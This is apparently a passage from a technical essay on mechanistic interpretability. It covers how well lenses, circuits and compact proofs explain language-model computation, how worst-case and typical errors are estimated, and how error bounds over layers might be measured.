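The method is crude in places. To erase grammatical relations, Elazar and colleagues had to remove 738 of BERT's 768 directions, and removing random directions did nearly as much damage. BERT could also see the words it was predicting in this test. When they hid those words, accuracy was 57.7 percent before any erasure. Erasing information about where phrases start lowered it by 0.8 points, while removing random directions lowered it by 0.3. So BERT may use this information a little when it can't see the word it is predicting. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025)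 repeated the original procedure and got somewhat different numbers but the same overall pattern.

Belrose and colleagues tested the tuned lens and found that the directions that most influenced its predictions usually influenced the model's output as well. But a model can also use directions that a lens doesn't pick up. In the two-number network, the model uses $b$, which has no effect on the logit lens's prediction.

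### Exact for one text

*Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) shows how to write a language model's whole computation on a given text as a set of matrices, one for each input token. Multiplying each token's starting vector by its matrix and adding the results gives the model's final vector, with a relative error of about one millionth in 32-bit arithmetic. The method works on models from several families, with up to 70 billion parameters.

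The method treats the nonlinear parts as constants. For example, many models use the function $x \cdot \mathrm{sigmoid}(x)$ in their MLPs. At $x = 2$ the sigmoid is 0.88, so the output is 1.76. Freezing the sigmoid at 0.88 gives the linear function $0.88x$, which is exact at $x = 2$. But at $x = 1$ it gives 0.88, while the true output is 0.73. It also underestimates the effect of small changes near $x = 2$. When $x$ rises from 2 to 2.01, the true output rises by 0.0109, but the frozen version rises by only 0.0088.

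Golden freezes the attention weights and the normalisation in the same way, and states that the match does not extend to nearby inputs and that every new text needs new matrices. By contrast, the ordinary Jacobian gives the model's response to a tiny change in the input, but multiplying it by the input doesn't reproduce the output.

The difference can be very large for a layer that amplifies errors. The earlier sine example, $x + 0.01\sin(1000x)$, turns $x = 1$ into about 1.008. Freezing everything except one factor of $x$ gives an exact linear account in which the layer multiplies its input by about 1.008. Using that account to estimate error growth would suggest that the layer leaves errors almost unchanged, but the true derivative at that point is about 6.6, so very small errors grow by about that factor.

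### How averages hide rare failures

A lens or an explanation usually comes with an average score over many texts. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) instead examined the worst cases for three published circuits. It tested each circuit on a million pairs of prompts, using one prompt as the input and the other to supply activations for everything outside the circuit. For each pair, it measured the KL divergence between the circuit's prediction and the full model's.

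| Circuit's task | Average KL | 99th percentile | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing which of two people receives something | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Naming the next parameter in a program's documentation | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Completing a range of years with a later year | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

The average errors are already high, partly because the pairs mixed unrelated prompts. The worst cases for the task with two people often involved a kiss or a necklace. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suspect that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. The circuit for years did much better, and its top token matched the model's even in the ten worst cases.

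Finding rare failures by random testing takes many prompts. If an explanation fails on one prompt in 10,000, a test with 1,000 random prompts will miss the failure about 90 percent of the time, and a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once takes about 30,000. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculate that about 31,000 independent prompts are enough to put a limit on the 99.9th percentile of the error with 99.9 percent confidence, but this still leaves the error on one prompt in a thousand without a limit.

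### Turning explanations into proofs

A proof can cover every input without running the model on each one. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* builds such proofs from explanations of how a model works. It studies 151 small transformers trained to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each has one layer with a single attention head and no MLP, and their average accuracy is 99.92 percent. The explanation is that the model attends more to larger numbers, about 3.4 times as much for each increase of 1, and copies the number it attends to.

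To turn this into a guarantee, a proof assumes that everything the explanation leaves out takes the values that would reduce the model's accuracy most. If the model still gets an input right, the proof counts that input as correct. The researchers tried 102 versions of the proof, which relied on the explanation to different degrees. The table shows four of them.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
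|---|---|---|
| Run all 16.8 million inputs | About 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Split the model into three paths and check each fully | About 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the explanation to check far fewer cases | About 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also avoid multiplying out the matrices for two of the paths | About 2 million | 28.3% |

The models are the same in every row. The guarantee drops because the shorter proofs have to allow for errors that don't occur. Some of the least informed short proofs guaranteed only about 0.0003 percent.

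The main obstacle was what the researchers call compounding structureless errors. A model's attention scores come from a product of four matrices. After the main patterns were removed from each matrix, what remained looked like noise. In the model the researchers examined most closely, this noise changed the difference between two attention scores by at most 1.85. The attention scores of neighbouring numbers differ by about 7, so the noise is harmless.

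Proving that it is harmless is much harder without multiplying the matrices out. Multiplying the largest stretching factors of the matrices gives a limit of 43. A measure of each matrix's size that takes less computation gives 2,732, about six times the whole range of scores from 0 to 63. The researchers' best method for this step gave 5.67, but they had to design it for the purpose.

Even within one attention head, it can be hard to prove that small errors stay small, even when they do. The researchers speculate that there is often no short, understandable reason why noise doesn't build up in a network. If so, an explanation could be good enough to trust in practice and still not lead to a useful proof.

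Later work has extended the method. *Modular addition without black-boxes* explains the MLP in models that earlier researchers had only partly understood. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) obtained bounds for a large fraction of the networks it studied. Many of the networks without bounds did not fit the explanation, so a failed proof can indicate that the explanation does not fit the network. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using compact proofs to grade any mechanistic explanation for accuracy and simplicity.

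The closest attempt to bound this error in a deeper language model is *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026). A crosscoder resembles an SAE but uses one set of features to rebuild the activations of many layers. The paper bounds the error layer by layer, much as the general bound derived earlier does. For TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a small model that writes children's stories, the bound was too loose to guarantee anything about the whole model and was informative only within single MLP layers. Much of the error that each layer adds arises when several features act on the same neuron. Penalising this overlap during training raised the strongest feature's average share of a neuron's input from 30 to 80 percent and increased reconstruction error by only about 20 percent. The bounds can probably be tightened, but they would need to improve a great deal to be useful for a whole model.

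### Estimating the typical error

Worst-case proofs assume that errors combine in the most harmful way. An alternative is to assume that they combine like random noise unless there is reason to think otherwise. In the compact-proofs work, this would have given a much closer estimate for the attention scores. When the leftover matrices were replaced with random ones of similar size, the largest difference was about 1.31. The true figure was 1.85, so the random estimate was about 30 percent too low, while the worst-case limit of 43 was too high by a factor of 23. However, a guaranteed upper limit can't be below the true value, so the random estimate can't serve as one.

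Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, developed this kind of estimate for networks with random weights. They describe the activations at each layer by their averages, correlations and a few higher-order statistics, and calculate how each layer changes these statistics without running any inputs through the network. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method sometimes matched the accuracy of random sampling with less than a hundredth of the computation.

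The method in Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* did especially well on rare events, which matter most for safety. Sampling $N$ inputs gives almost no information about the probability of an event much rarer than one in $N$. The paper reports that, with similar computation, the method sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times lower than $1/N$ to within 30 percent.

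Depth can also make the error harder to reduce. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error is at most proportional to $(L/n)^K$, where $L$ is the number of hidden layers, $n$ is the width and $K$ is the highest order of statistic they track. With 4 layers and 256 neurons, $L/n$ is 1/64, so tracking one more order could reduce the squared error up to 64-fold, ignoring constants. In a network as deep as it is wide, $L/n$ is 1, so an extra order would bring no such gain.

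The method doesn't yet work for trained networks, where specific higher-order patterns can matter much more. Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* also aims for a full understanding that an algorithm can use, rather than a partial one that a person can follow. Even complete success might therefore give us reliable estimates but no readable explanation.

### What a readable prediction does establish

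The reply to the sceptic is right about one kind of explanation. Suppose we explain the first 20 layers of a 40-layer model and then apply a lens, without trying to explain the other 20. Let $p_{20}$ be the model's reading at layer 20, $p_{40}$ its final prediction and $q_{20}$ the reading from our explanation. Let $D$ be the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of tokens. Then

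$$D(q_{20}, p_{40}) \le D(q_{20}, p_{20}) + D(p_{20}, p_{40})$$

The last term is small if the final prediction is readable at layer 20. The other term depends on how much the error grows in the first 20 layers and how sensitive the lens is to it. The later layers don't appear in the bound, so how much they amplify errors doesn't affect it. If errors grow by 20 percent per layer, an early error would be about 38 times as large by layer 20 and about 1,470 times as large by layer 40.

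This is a benefit of readability. In the two-number example with the roles swapped, the shortened explanation correctly answers "yes", whereas the full one gives the wrong answer. The drawback is that a lens replaces half the network. We learn what the later layers usually predict but not how they compute it, and the bound is useless on texts where those layers change the prediction read by the lens.

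Readable predictions can also be evidence against some rough accounts of where in the network a computation happens. If the logit lens ranks the right answer first at layer 20 on nearly every prompt, the model is unlikely to start computing the answer only at layer 30. This may be enough for someone who wants to know roughly at which layer an answer forms.

### Measurements that would give a bound

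Bounding the error of an explanation that covers every layer takes more. Imagine switching from the real network to the explanation one layer at a time, starting from the bottom. Each switch adds one new error, which then passes through the real layers above it. Adding up the effects of all the switches gives the total change in the output. The explanation is therefore certain to choose the same token as the model if

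$$\sum_t G_t\,\|r_t\| < m$$

Here $r_t$ is the new error at layer $t$, and $m$ is the gap between the model's two highest scores. $G_t$ is the largest change, per unit of that error, that the real layers above can produce in the score gap between the winning token and any rival.

In the two-number network with the roles swapped, the model starts at $(2, 0)$ and the explanation wrongly sets $b$ to 0.01, an initial error of 0.01. Here $G$ is 729 and $m$ is 2. The error times $G$ is 7.29, so the guarantee does not apply, and the explanation fails. If the error were 0.001, the product would be 0.73 and the guarantee would hold.

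Researchers have to measure $r_t$ on the activations that the explanation produces. $G_t$ has to hold along the whole line between the vectors before and after the switch, because a derivative at one end could miss a steep boundary in between. And $m$ varies from token to token, so an explanation that is safe on most tokens can still fail at a near-tie.

A bound is mainly useful for texts that nobody has tried, so it needs limits on $r_t$, $G_t$ and $m$ that hold over a whole set of inputs. Hadad and colleagues prove a similar kind of bound without treating the layers separately. They feed the same input to a network and its circuit, and use verification software to prove that the two outputs differ by at most a chosen amount for every input in a region around a given image. They report that very small changes to the input could break circuits chosen by ordinary sampling.

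The experiments cover the kind of vision models that verification researchers commonly use, which are far smaller than current language models. The region to certify is also less obvious for text. A slightly altered image is still an image, but most points near a word's vector don't correspond to any word, and two sentences with the same meaning may have very different input vectors.
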